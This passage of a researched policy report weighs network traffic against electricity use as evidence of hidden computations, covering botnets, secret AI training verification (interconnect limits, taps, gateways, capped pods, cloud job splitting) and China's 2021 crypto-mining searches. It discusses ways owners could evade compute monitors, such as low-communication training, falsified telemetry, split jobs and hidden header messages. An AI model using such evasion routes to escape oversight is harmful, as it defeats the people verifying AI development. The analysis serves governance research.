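An access provider pays for the equipment to detect a botnet, the warnings to customers and the support calls from confused customers, but most of the benefit goes to the botnet's victims on other networks. Plume argues that providers still have their own reasons to act, because proxy traffic can destabilise home networks and expose providers to liability. A quiet computation would cause neither problem. A provider might welcome a customer who pays for a fast business line and uses it steadily for AI training.

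Old records are often missing when an investigator needs them. At 50 bytes each, records of Lumen's 200 billion daily flow sessions would fill about ten terabytes a day, or 900 terabytes over three months. An operator that deletes its records after two weeks cannot tell an investigator who contacted a server months earlier, and if it sampled its traffic, some of those contacts may never have been recorded.

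Running a botnet across borders is also easier than enforcing a court order across them. Popa's relay servers were at hosting companies in several countries, its alleged operator was in Israel, and its devices were all over the world. An earlier operation took over many of its domains in June 2025, but someone registered dozens of replacements within two weeks. Google could act against Videostrong partly because the company depended on Google's certification. Investigators would have no such leverage over a developer using its own computers.

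### American and European law

US federal law protects the content of communications more strongly than metadata. The Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting content, with a limited exception for providers that need to do so to run their service or protect their property. The Pen Register Act, which covers addresses and routing data, allows a provider to record them to operate its network or protect its users from abuse. Investigators normally need a court order to have a provider record this data in real time, but to get one they only have to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a current investigation.

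The Stored Communications Act restricts which stored records providers may volunteer to the government, though they may give metadata to private companies. In *United States v. Forrester* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the government did not need a warrant to monitor the addresses a suspect contacted and the total volume of his data. No general federal law requires providers to keep flow records, but investigators can make a provider preserve what it has for 90 days while they seek an order.

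The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and then revived it only temporarily.

The European Union protects metadata more strictly. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a provider must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs them to carry the communication, with exceptions such as billing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, network security is a legitimate reason for processing personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed replacement for the ePrivacy Directive, which left the directive in force.

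The EU's Court of Justice has also limited what data governments can make internet providers keep. In 2014, it struck down a directive that made providers keep everyone's traffic data for between six months and two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention of traffic data only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat to national security. To fight serious crime, governments have to limit retention to particular people or places, although they may require providers to record which customer had which IP address.

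Both systems can allow a provider to look for botnets that threaten its network or customers. A developer who secretly trains an AI model on their own machines doesn't threaten either in that way, so a provider that searched for such training would have a weaker claim to the security exceptions. A government that wanted routine searches would probably need a new law.

### The privacy objection and targeted sharing

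Bulk flow monitoring records the contacts of everyone, nearly all of whom have done nothing to justify suspicion. Even without any content, contacts can reveal very private matters, as when someone connects to an abortion clinic, then a helpline and then a lawyer. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell inferred medical conditions and gun ownership from volunteers' call records in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016).

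A search for coordination is especially intrusive because it looks for people who associate with one another. A banned union whose members all check the same obscure server looks much like a small botnet, so a government that can find the botnet can also find the union. Because of the base-rate problem, most people flagged would be innocent, and they might never learn that anyone had examined their records. Encryption does not protect them, because the search uses only metadata. A later government can also use the records for purposes that nobody accepted when collection began.

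Defenders of cooperation can reply that it doesn't require bulk monitoring. An investigator who has a command server's address can ask providers to search for lines that contact it. Each provider then warns the affected customers and tells the investigator only how many there were. In the earlier example of 100 million lines, a general detector flagged 99,990 innocent households. A search for the server's address would flag only the few innocent households that had contacted it for some other reason. Telekom Security's search started from a clue of this kind, and the lists of control servers that Lumen shares provide such clues.

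Providers wouldn't need old records if the computation was still running. They could start recording contacts with the suspect address on the day of the request. A machine that checks in every ten minutes would appear within the hour, and one that connects once a day would appear by the next evening, as long as the provider recorded all traffic rather than a sample. They would miss the earlier history, such as when the computation started and which machines had already left.

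But targeted sharing requires a lead. For Popa and XCPE, the leads came from captured programs, purchased devices, a website under attack and a company that was already watching thousands of home networks for unusual traffic. Targeted sharing is then enough to map a botnet like these, and the privacy objection to bulk searches makes it much the better choice. A private computation that attacks nobody and runs on its owner's machines might provide no lead, and a bulk search would then be the only way to discover it from traffic.

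## Recognising AI training from its traffic

Secret AI training is the private computation of most concern in governance proposals. Whether an observer can detect it from traffic depends largely on whether the owner has declared the machines. The owner of a declared facility tells a regulator or treaty partner what hardware it has and accepts monitoring. Premise 4 then holds by agreement, because the two sides can put a monitor on every cable. The observer also has an easier task, because it only has to work out what known chips are doing and doesn't have to search millions of internet connections to find them.

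### Why training and inference differ

Suppose an international agreement lets companies serve customers with existing AI models but forbids them to train larger ones. Training and inference run on the same chips, and in both, each copy of a large model is spread across dozens of chips or more that exchange a lot of data. The two differ in the traffic between copies. In conventional training, the copies average their gradients at every step, while in inference each copy processes separate customer requests and doesn't need to exchange data with the others.

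Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

- **Training.** At two bytes per parameter, each group of chips sends 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step and receives as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes per second.
- **Inference.** A group of 72 chips handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second.

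On these rough figures, training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic between groups of chips as inference does. An interconnect limit caps the data rate between groups at a level that is ample for inference but far too low for conventional training.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets crossing the link, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds. The researchers trained two language models in the ordinary way, one of them a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They also ran models that generate text, images and video. They then trained the Llama model again with DiLoCo, the low-communication method, so that the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps.

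| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 to 3 GB per second, continuously |
| Low-communication training | None for long periods, then spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 kB per second |
| Image generation | Bursts of about 700 kB per second |
| Video generation | Less frequent bursts, below 1 MB per second |

The researchers' alarm goes off if traffic exceeds 1 megabyte per second or 2 gigabytes in an hour. Conventional training produced at least 2,000 times the per-second limit. Text generation stayed at a hundredth of that limit, but image generation came close to it. If image generation's bursts ran back to back for an hour, they would add up to 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend setting the limit to suit the service a cluster provides. Loading a model onto the chips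 also exceeds the limit, so the rules would need an exception for rare, one-way transfers.

Low-communication training cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the alarm still detected it because each spike was at least 150 times the limit. A hard cap of 1 megabyte per second would have been less effective against it. For this small model, transferring 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours, so the cap would have slowed the training without preventing it. Conventional training would have been impractical under the cap, because transferring 10 terabytes would take about 116 days.

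The experiment did not include the heavy compression that Covenant-72B used. A Covenant-72B peer would still have set off the alarm, since it received an average of 25 megabytes per second over the day.

### What the test leaves open

The researchers call their work a starting point, and it has serious limitations. They used a tiny cluster of four chips and models small enough to fit on one or two of them. Production systems often spread one copy of a model over many servers. In the earlier example of a 72-billion-parameter model cut in two, the halves exchanged about 16 megabytes per second during inference, 16 times this limit. A verifier would therefore have to draw the boundary around each complete copy, which requires knowing how the owner has arranged the chips. Training that fits inside the boundary would escape the limit.

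Sarbakysh and Moskvin's data came from software on the owner's servers, so a dishonest owner could falsify it. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at their graphs, and they did not test experimental jobs or non-AI work such as weather simulation.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, and they did not test it either. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the work is therefore inference. More than 800 scattered machines helped to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those doing the training. The machines generating answers mostly need an updated copy of the parameters now and then, which is about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To a monitor, they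 might look like an inference cluster that keeps reloading its model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference could become an unreliable basis for regulation as models gain more ability from extra computation during inference and from light retraining.

A verifier in a declared facility can use other evidence besides traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) classified workloads using nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Only two of the nine concern data transfer. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a facility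 that ran 10,000 such jobs a day would have about 300 false alarms a day. An inspector with access to the facility could investigate these, but an internet provider could not do the same for 300 flagged households.

These readings, too, are only as trustworthy as the chips and software that report them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the chips' electrical activity with an external probe. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

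### Network taps and recomputation

An interconnect limit uses only metadata, whereas a network tap copies the traffic itself so a verifier can later check what the chips computed. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Tapping the much busier links inside would cost between 0.2% and 1.5%, and would probably have to rely on random samples.

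The owner will not want to hand over customers' conversations or its own trade secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a procedure that avoids this:

1. The tap copies the traffic and computes hashes of it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the data.
2. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
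4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the recorded requests, and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
5. The verifier learns whether the records match and comply with the rules, but does not see the data.

Random checks can be sparse, because finding one forbidden job is enough to expose a cheating owner. If the owner runs 5,000 forbidden jobs and the verifier checks one record in a thousand, the chance of missing all of them is 0.999^5,000, or 0.7%.

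But a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, and hardware sometimes fails. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, and that cheaters could pass off violations as faults if the verifier excused every fault. Premise 5 applies here too, though the verifier has far better means of investigating each alarm.

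Taps could also enforce rules that an interconnect limit cannot, such as a rule that allows only approved models. An unapproved model answering questions would produce about as much traffic as an approved one, but recomputing its answers with the declared model would give different results.

### The Oxford gateway

Rival governments would not trust each other's network taps. The cluster's owner might suspect that a tap leaks secrets, and the verifier might suspect that the owner is sending results out without the tap recording them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published at Oxford, describes a design intended to solve this without any chip that both sides have to trust.

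Their gateway sits where the data centre connects to the outside world. A glass-fibre splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The gateway also removes some places where the owner could hide a message. It evens out the timing of packets and overwrites the parts of their headers that a sender may choose freely. It fills those parts with random numbers that both sides generate together, so neither can hide a message in them.

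The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it wouldn't directly stop the computation. It relies on guards, cameras or sensors to ensure that no other link exists, and on a separate system for recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. They explicitly leave undeclared computers out of scope.

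### Lucid Computing's capped pods

The company Lucid Computing proposes a simpler first stage that data centres could adopt sooner, with taps and recomputation to follow. Recomputation is complicated and would require access to model parameters and customer data. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would divide a data centre into pods, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. It then adds two restrictions:

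- A device at the edge of each pod caps traffic at 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. By Lucid's estimate, even image-heavy inference needs at most half of that.
- A router assigns each incoming request to a pod at random, and pods cannot contact one another directly.

The design's example is a pod of 72 chips that can run a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times as large would take at least 480 terabytes of fast memory, and one pod has 13.5, so the model would have to be spread over about 36 pods. Those pods would constantly need to pass intermediate results to one another. Each result has to reach a pod that holds the next part of the model, but the router would send most results elsewhere. DiLoCo would not help much, because it relies on each site holding a complete copy of the model.

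Lucid Computing estimates that such training would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal. A run that 440 pods could otherwise finish in three months would take 10,000 pods about four years. An AI research tool produced the estimate, and nobody had yet built or attacked the system when Lucid published the figure. Raising the cap tenfold would cut the multiple tenfold. The multiple could also fall to about 25 if the owner could choose which pods share a router, so Lucid wants auditors to reshuffle the pods regularly.

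The cap alone would be a weak defence. Covenant-72B's average download rate was a fifth of the cap, so most of the protection comes from the small pods and random routing. Lucid makes no claim about models that fit in one pod, or about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a single pod.

### Training split among cloud accounts

When chips are rented, the cloud company has declared its data centre, but a customer may conceal what a job is for. A developer could also split one training run into several jobs, each too small for the law to require a report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

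Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect customers who split AI training into smaller jobs to avoid detection. The company first compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the data rate between servers. A job that exceeds any of the three is at least potentially training. The company then adds up suspicious jobs that a customer runs one after another, and those that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data.

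Suppose the law requires a report at 10^26 operations, and the company treats any job above 10^24 as suspicious. A customer runs 20 parallel jobs of 5 × 10^24 operations each. None needs a report on its own, but all are suspicious. If they exchange enough data, the company adds them up, and the total of 10^26 requires a report.

The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host training on this scale, that they check their customers' identities, and that they share reports with each other or with a regulator. It is supported by argument rather than experiment. Seferis and Fist note that it could fail if the parts of a training run exchange almost no data.

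### How large decentralised training is

None of these systems covers undeclared machines. How much those machines matter depends partly on how large a model people can train over ordinary internet connections. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time. But the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

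Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than the number of chips that such projects can gather. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. Two comparisons suggest how far such networks might grow:

- At Folding@home's peak speed, a network could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4.
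- Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on an AI data centre would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in late 2025.

From these, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger.

In May 2026, Rahman listed Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. That figure is within Epoch AI's range from five months earlier, so the largest run was below the trend of 20-fold annual growth, but five months is too short to show that growth has slowed. If the largest run grew 20-fold in the year after Covenant-72B, it would use about 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations.

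### Open projects and hidden ones

The projects in these estimates are publicly announced, so a regulator can find them without traffic analysis. Kryś and colleagues worry about whether the regulator could then act against them. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes machines and nobody is in charge. A government can order a company to stop, but a network with no central coordinator has no obvious party to hold accountable and can't be shut down from one place. The same could be true of a dangerous model running on such a network. Decentralised training could also spread powerful capabilities to more people, particularly if companies stop publishing their models' parameters.

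Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training, which could counter the concentration of power in a few companies and let hospitals or other owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. They point out that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the number needed, so export controls on chips remain relevant.

Hidden training is more likely to be distributed across sites all controlled by one developer. Detection matters in this case because a regulator can't enforce a limit on training it doesn't know about.

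### Rahman's assessment

Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet providers as "very low" in effectiveness against both private developers and states. The rating is a judgement based on published training methods, not a trial, and he calls for more research. The rarity of training sites supports his rating. If there were 100 sites among 100 million subscriber lines, a detector that found them all and wrongly flagged only one innocent line in 10,000 would still flag about 10,000 innocent lines, so only about 1% of the flagged lines would be training sites.

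He recommends four other measures, and rates them as follows:

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

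A registry would record who owns each AI chip and every transfer. Distributed training is less efficient than training in one place, so hiding it would require more chips to be missing from the registry. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering coded messages from known servers. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Many chips already in use can't do this.

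Whistleblowers are also useful, because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might talk. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites at short notice between 2011 and 2022. Finding a single site could provide evidence that leads to the rest.

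Rahman would combine these measures with ordinary intelligence work, such as tracing large purchases of chips. He doesn't expect any one of them to defeat a determined state.

### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different situations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are optimistic about known chips whose owner has agreed to a limit, while Rahman is pessimistic about unknown chips behind ordinary internet connections. Both positions have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. Rahman and Cankaya work there, and a member of its governance team supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project.

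In a declared data centre, traffic above 1 megabyte per second between two groups of chips breaks an agreed rule, whatever its purpose, but on a home connection the same rate is ordinary for streaming video. Rahman also rejects caps on public internet speeds, because they would have to be so low that they would harm all other users.

Researchers disagree about whether low-communication training in the cloud can be recognised from its traffic. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a large volume of data, exchanged at regular and recognisable intervals. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask such patterns.

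Covenant-72B offers some support to each side. Local steps and compression together cut its uploads more than 4,000-fold, far more than Seferis and Fist considered, yet each peer still received about two terabytes a day. A cloud company could notice that volume and also see that the chips were running at full load. An access provider would see only the volume, and many businesses download that much for other reasons.

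Future training methods could weaken the case for detection in both settings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that better algorithms might bring training below their limit, and Seferis and Fist say that near-zero communication would defeat their procedure. Such advances would affect recomputation less, because it checks what the chips did rather than how much they communicated. However, recomputation works only on declared chips.

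## Traffic compared with energy use as evidence

When nobody has declared the chips, an investigator has to rely on traces that reach the outside world, mainly network traffic and electricity use. The claim that traffic is the better evidence is hard to judge as it stands, because the two signals measure different things. Electricity use follows the amount of computing:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

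Energy use, including cooling, depends mainly on how much computing the machines do, while traffic depends on how much they coordinate. A machine that works alone for a month sends almost no data, but it uses about as much electricity as one that does the same work and reports every minute.

Dispersing a computation therefore weakens the evidence from energy use and strengthens the evidence from traffic. Suppose a developer moves 10 megawatts of AI chips from one hall to 500 rented offices. The total energy use stays the same, but each office uses only 20 kilowatts, about as much as each of the small sites in Rahman's argument. That would stand out in a flat but not in a supermarket. Meanwhile, data that used to travel on cables inside the hall now has to cross public networks.

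### China's two searches in 2021

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining used both network traffic and electricity use as evidence. Chinese miners once supplied over 75% of Bitcoin's computing power. The government turned against mining in the spring of 2021, and on 24 September it published a national notice that prohibited new projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, as reported in Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Power departments were to watch for abnormal electricity use, telecommunications departments to check networks for mining traffic, and banks to look for unusual payments, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, a newspaper article of January 2022.

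The largest mines used so much power that a grid operator could hardly overlook them. In the first nine months of 2021, Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects and expected to save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 17 megawatts per project. Stealing electricity did not always hide a mine. In 2019, a power company in Jiangsu province told the police about several buildings with low meter readings. Two months later, the police arrested 22 people who had been running 4,000 Bitcoin machines on stolen power (Xu, 2019, *Jiangsu Police Bust Crypto Collective That Stole USD2.9 Million in Electricity*).

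Smaller operations called for a different search. In October 2021, Jiangsu's telecommunications regulator announced that it had found 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining. Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* gives the regulator's totals as 136.77 megabits per second of traffic related to mining pools and 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. The averages per address are:

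- Traffic: 136.77 million bits per second / 4,502 = about 30 kilobits per second
- Power: 260,000 kWh / 24 hours / 4,502 = about 2.4 kilowatts

A video stream of 5 megabits per second carries over 150 times as much data as the average address, so the regulator could not have found these miners by traffic volume. The average address uses about as much power as an electric kettle left on day and night, which is a lot for a home but very little for a factory. All 4,502 addresses together used less electricity than one average project in Inner Mongolia.

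The authorities identified the miners by where their traffic went. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) quotes a miner who explained that the authorities already had the addresses of the major pools. With help from the three state-owned internet providers, they could see which customers connected to them. A leaked document, apparently from an investigation in Shanghai, listed miners' addresses beside the pool each one contacted and the currency it was probably mining. Some miners said that their provider had called them and then sent staff to inspect.

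Network operators can also detect mining by comparing ordinary flow records with a list of pool addresses. NISL's *Mining Trojan Monitoring of CERNET* describes a system that does this with NetFlow data from China's education network. Its developers use records of name lookups to add new pool addresses to the list daily.

Jiangsu's averages are rough. The average traffic is about 50 times the earlier estimate for one Bitcoin machine, while the average power is about right for one machine, so the traffic total may include other data or describe a peak. The regulator also reported a total computing speed of just over 10 petahashes per second. Even Bitcoin machines from 2016 would need only about one megawatt to reach that speed, less than a tenth of the reported power. Graphics cards mining Ether could account for much of the rest, because they perform far fewer hashes for the same electricity.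 The regulator may also have estimated the power rather than measured it, since a telecommunications regulator has no electricity meters of its own.

### What inspectors found in Zhejiang

In neighbouring Zhejiang, officials checked some of the suspected addresses in person. They started with 4,699 addresses and picked out 184 that belonged to 77 public bodies, such as government agencies and research institutes. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* reports that inspections confirmed mining at 119 of the 184, which would be a success rate of 65%. However, CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021) gives 119 as the number of addresses linked to the 20 bodies that inspectors visited. On that reading, 119 is the number of addresses covered by the inspections, not the number where mining was confirmed.

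A later account from China's anti-corruption commission, which Forkast also summarised, gives different figures again, with 183 addresses at 78 public bodies. The 20 bodies that inspectors visited had 36 addresses, and the inspectors found that 14 of the 20 were mining deliberately. Overall, 34 bodies had mined deliberately, and malware was mining on computers at another 32. If these totals refer to the same 78 bodies, the search correctly identified mining at 66 of them, or 85%.

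But nearly half of those 66 organizations were victims whose machines had been infected. A connection to a mining pool is strong evidence that a machine is mining, but it doesn't reliably show that the owner knows. Measuring electricity use would not have shown whether the owners knew either, because infected machines also use more power.

The authorities stopped 68 mining machines, about two for each institution that had mined deliberately. At one to three kilowatts per machine, two machines would draw only a few kilowatts in an institution that may use hundreds, so monitoring electricity use would probably have missed most of these miners. CoinDesk similarly notes that graphics cards are harder to locate than specialised Bitcoin machines because they need less power.

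### Finding miners without a list of pools

A list of mining pools is never complete, because miners can connect through a proxy or join an unlisted private pool. A pool's address may also host unrelated services. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise mining from the traffic itself.

*Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements* (2019) reported that a model using only flow records was about as accurate as reading the payloads. Koumar, Plný and Čejka point out in *Enhancing DeCrypto* (2023) that the 2019 study's mining data consisted of about 700 flows made in a laboratory, or 0.03% of the dataset, so accuracy on a real network could be much lower.

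Koumar and colleagues instead used three months of traffic from the Czech national research network and looked for the regular timing of miners' contacts with their pools. Their method has three steps:

1. It collects the flow records between one machine and one service into a series.
2. It tests each series of at least ten records with a Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which measures how strongly events at uneven times follow a regular cycle.
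3. It gives the periodic series to a classifier, which also uses packets, bytes, durations and gaps.

With 15 minutes of data per series, the classifier found 89% of the mining with a precision of 95%. With 24 hours, it found only 74% with a precision of 83%. Koumar and colleagues also write that there were no false positives. Precision below 100% means there were some, although stricter settings may have eliminated them.

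The 15-minute figures imply that about a third of the test data was mining and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. If only one series in a thousand were mining, precision would be about 4% at the same error rates. The researchers designed the classifier as one component of *DeCrypto*, an earlier system for backbone lines with millions of users. DeCrypto combines weak indications: a classifier's output, mining-related words in the website names that TLS reveals, and signs of the Stratum protocol. Adding the timing test raised the share of miners it found by 7.7%.

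*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks suspicious traffic by probing its destination, much as BotScan does. A classifier first examines encrypted connections ten packets at a time. Over half of the mining packets the researchers recorded were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. The system then sends each suspicious server the opening messages that miners use for Bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum. It can identify even a pool that refuses the login, because the error message has a recognisable format. The probe identified 147 of 149 known pool addresses. The other two were browser-mining services, which ignored anyone without a registered key.

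The classifier scored an F1 of 0.99, but the test was easy. About half of the packets came from mining. Shi and colleagues recorded the mining traffic on their own network and took the ordinary traffic from CIC-IDS2017, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two networks apart. The probe is more convincing because its evidence does not depend on the classifier's training data. Shi and colleagues report that it brings false positives below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%. The probe could not identify a private computation with an unknown protocol.

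### Five points of comparison

The Chinese searches and the detection studies suggest how the signals differ on five points.

| | Energy use | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator reduce it? | Only modestly, for the same amount of computing | Often a thousandfold or more, depending on the task |
| Does it stand out at one site? | In a home, yes; in a factory, often not | Rarely by volume; sometimes by destination or timing |
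| Does it link sites? | Hardly | Yes, if they contact one another or a shared server |
| Who holds the data? | Usually one local power company | Many internet providers, hosts and pools |
| What does it prove about purpose? | That something is using power | Mining, if the destination is a known pool; otherwise little |

Operators can reduce traffic far more than energy use. Modern Bitcoin machines use 14 to 17 joules per trillion hashes, while older ones use 25 or more, so new equipment saves a third or somewhat more of the electricity. SparseLoCo cut the data exchanged in training almost 900-fold, and a job loaded in advance needs almost no traffic. Mining software also lets an operator run machines more slowly, but then they do less work. Generating power on site hides the consumption from the power company without reducing it.

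A mining machine is easier to detect from energy use where normal use varies less. A machine drawing 2.4 kilowatts uses 58 kilowatt-hours a day. If a home normally uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 5, the machine adds more than 11 standard deviations, which any statistical test would detect. If a factory uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the same machine adds 0.06 standard deviations. Miners in China took advantage of this by making deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity, The Block reported. Others ran their machines for only part of the week.

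Traffic has its clearest advantage over energy use in linking sites to each other. An investigator who finds one site can look for others that contact the same obscure server, whereas two buildings with high electricity bills may be unrelated.

A power company already has meter readings for every customer in its area, so it can look for high consumption without new equipment. Traffic records are spread over many companies and often incomplete. In China, the state owned both the grid and the main internet providers, which made searches of both kinds of record unusually easy to organise.

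High energy use does not show what the energy is for, since kilns, greenhouses and car chargers also use a lot of power. Traffic is unusually good evidence of mining because mining pools are public services that anyone can list. The server for a private computation would appear on no list, and contact with it would prove nothing until someone examined the server.

Traffic is therefore better evidence than energy use for linking sites and, when the destination is known, for identifying what the machines are doing. But electricity use is a much better measure of how much computing takes place.

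### Mining after the ban

Mining continued despite both searches. Forkast reported that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021.

Estimates of China's share of Bitcoin mining show how easily miners can disguise their location. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculated national shares from the locations of the IP addresses that connected to several cooperating pools. China's share was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign proxies and later grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. The estimates also placed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no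 significant mines in either country.

So even the pools, which can see every miner's connection, were wrong about where the miners were. By then, Chinese miners were sharing advice about VPNs, partly because large pools had started refusing customers from mainland China.

More recent estimates put China third in the world for Bitcoin mining, behind the United States and Russia. In November 2025, the data company CryptoQuant estimated China's share at 15% to 20%, according to a Reuters report relayed by Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gave 14.1% for the last quarter of that year. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives 12.2% for the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 million trillion hashes per second. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion hashes, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than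 200 times the draw Jiangsu reported in 2021.

According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), these estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of mining software. Sales are a third kind of evidence, independent of traffic and electricity. The manufacturer Canaan made 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Rahman's proposed registry of AI chips would also rely on the fact that a large computation needs hardware that someone has to buy.

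Some of the 2.3 gigawatts probably escaped both methods. A mine with its own power supply and a proxy avoids both the power company's meters and the provider's list of pools. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) describes mining that moved off the grid, much of it apparently to Xinjiang, a thinly populated region with plentiful energy. It also notes that public data does not show where in the country the machines are.

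But mining can also persist because officials tolerate it. A source at a machine maker told Reuters that local governments had built more data centres than they needed, and that the surplus electricity and computing power had helped mining recover. When the authorities acted in Xinjiang in December 2025, they took about 13% of China's mining capacity offline, according to Philpot. They could evidently find large mines when they wanted to. The return of mining is therefore better evidence of the limits of enforcement than of either signal.

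### Combining the two signals

An investigator can combine signals by multiplying likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a site takes part, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site does not. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose one household in 10,000 takes part in a hidden computation, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The figures below are invented.

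| Evidence | Participants who show it | Other households that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant extra power of 2 kilowatts | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| Small, regular contacts with an unlisted server | 80% | 1% | 80 |

The power evidence alone gives a household odds of 120 to 9,999, a probability of 1.2%. The traffic evidence alone gives 0.8%. If the two are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 120 × 80 = 9,600 and the probability rises to 49%, which can justify a closer look even though each signal is of little use alone.

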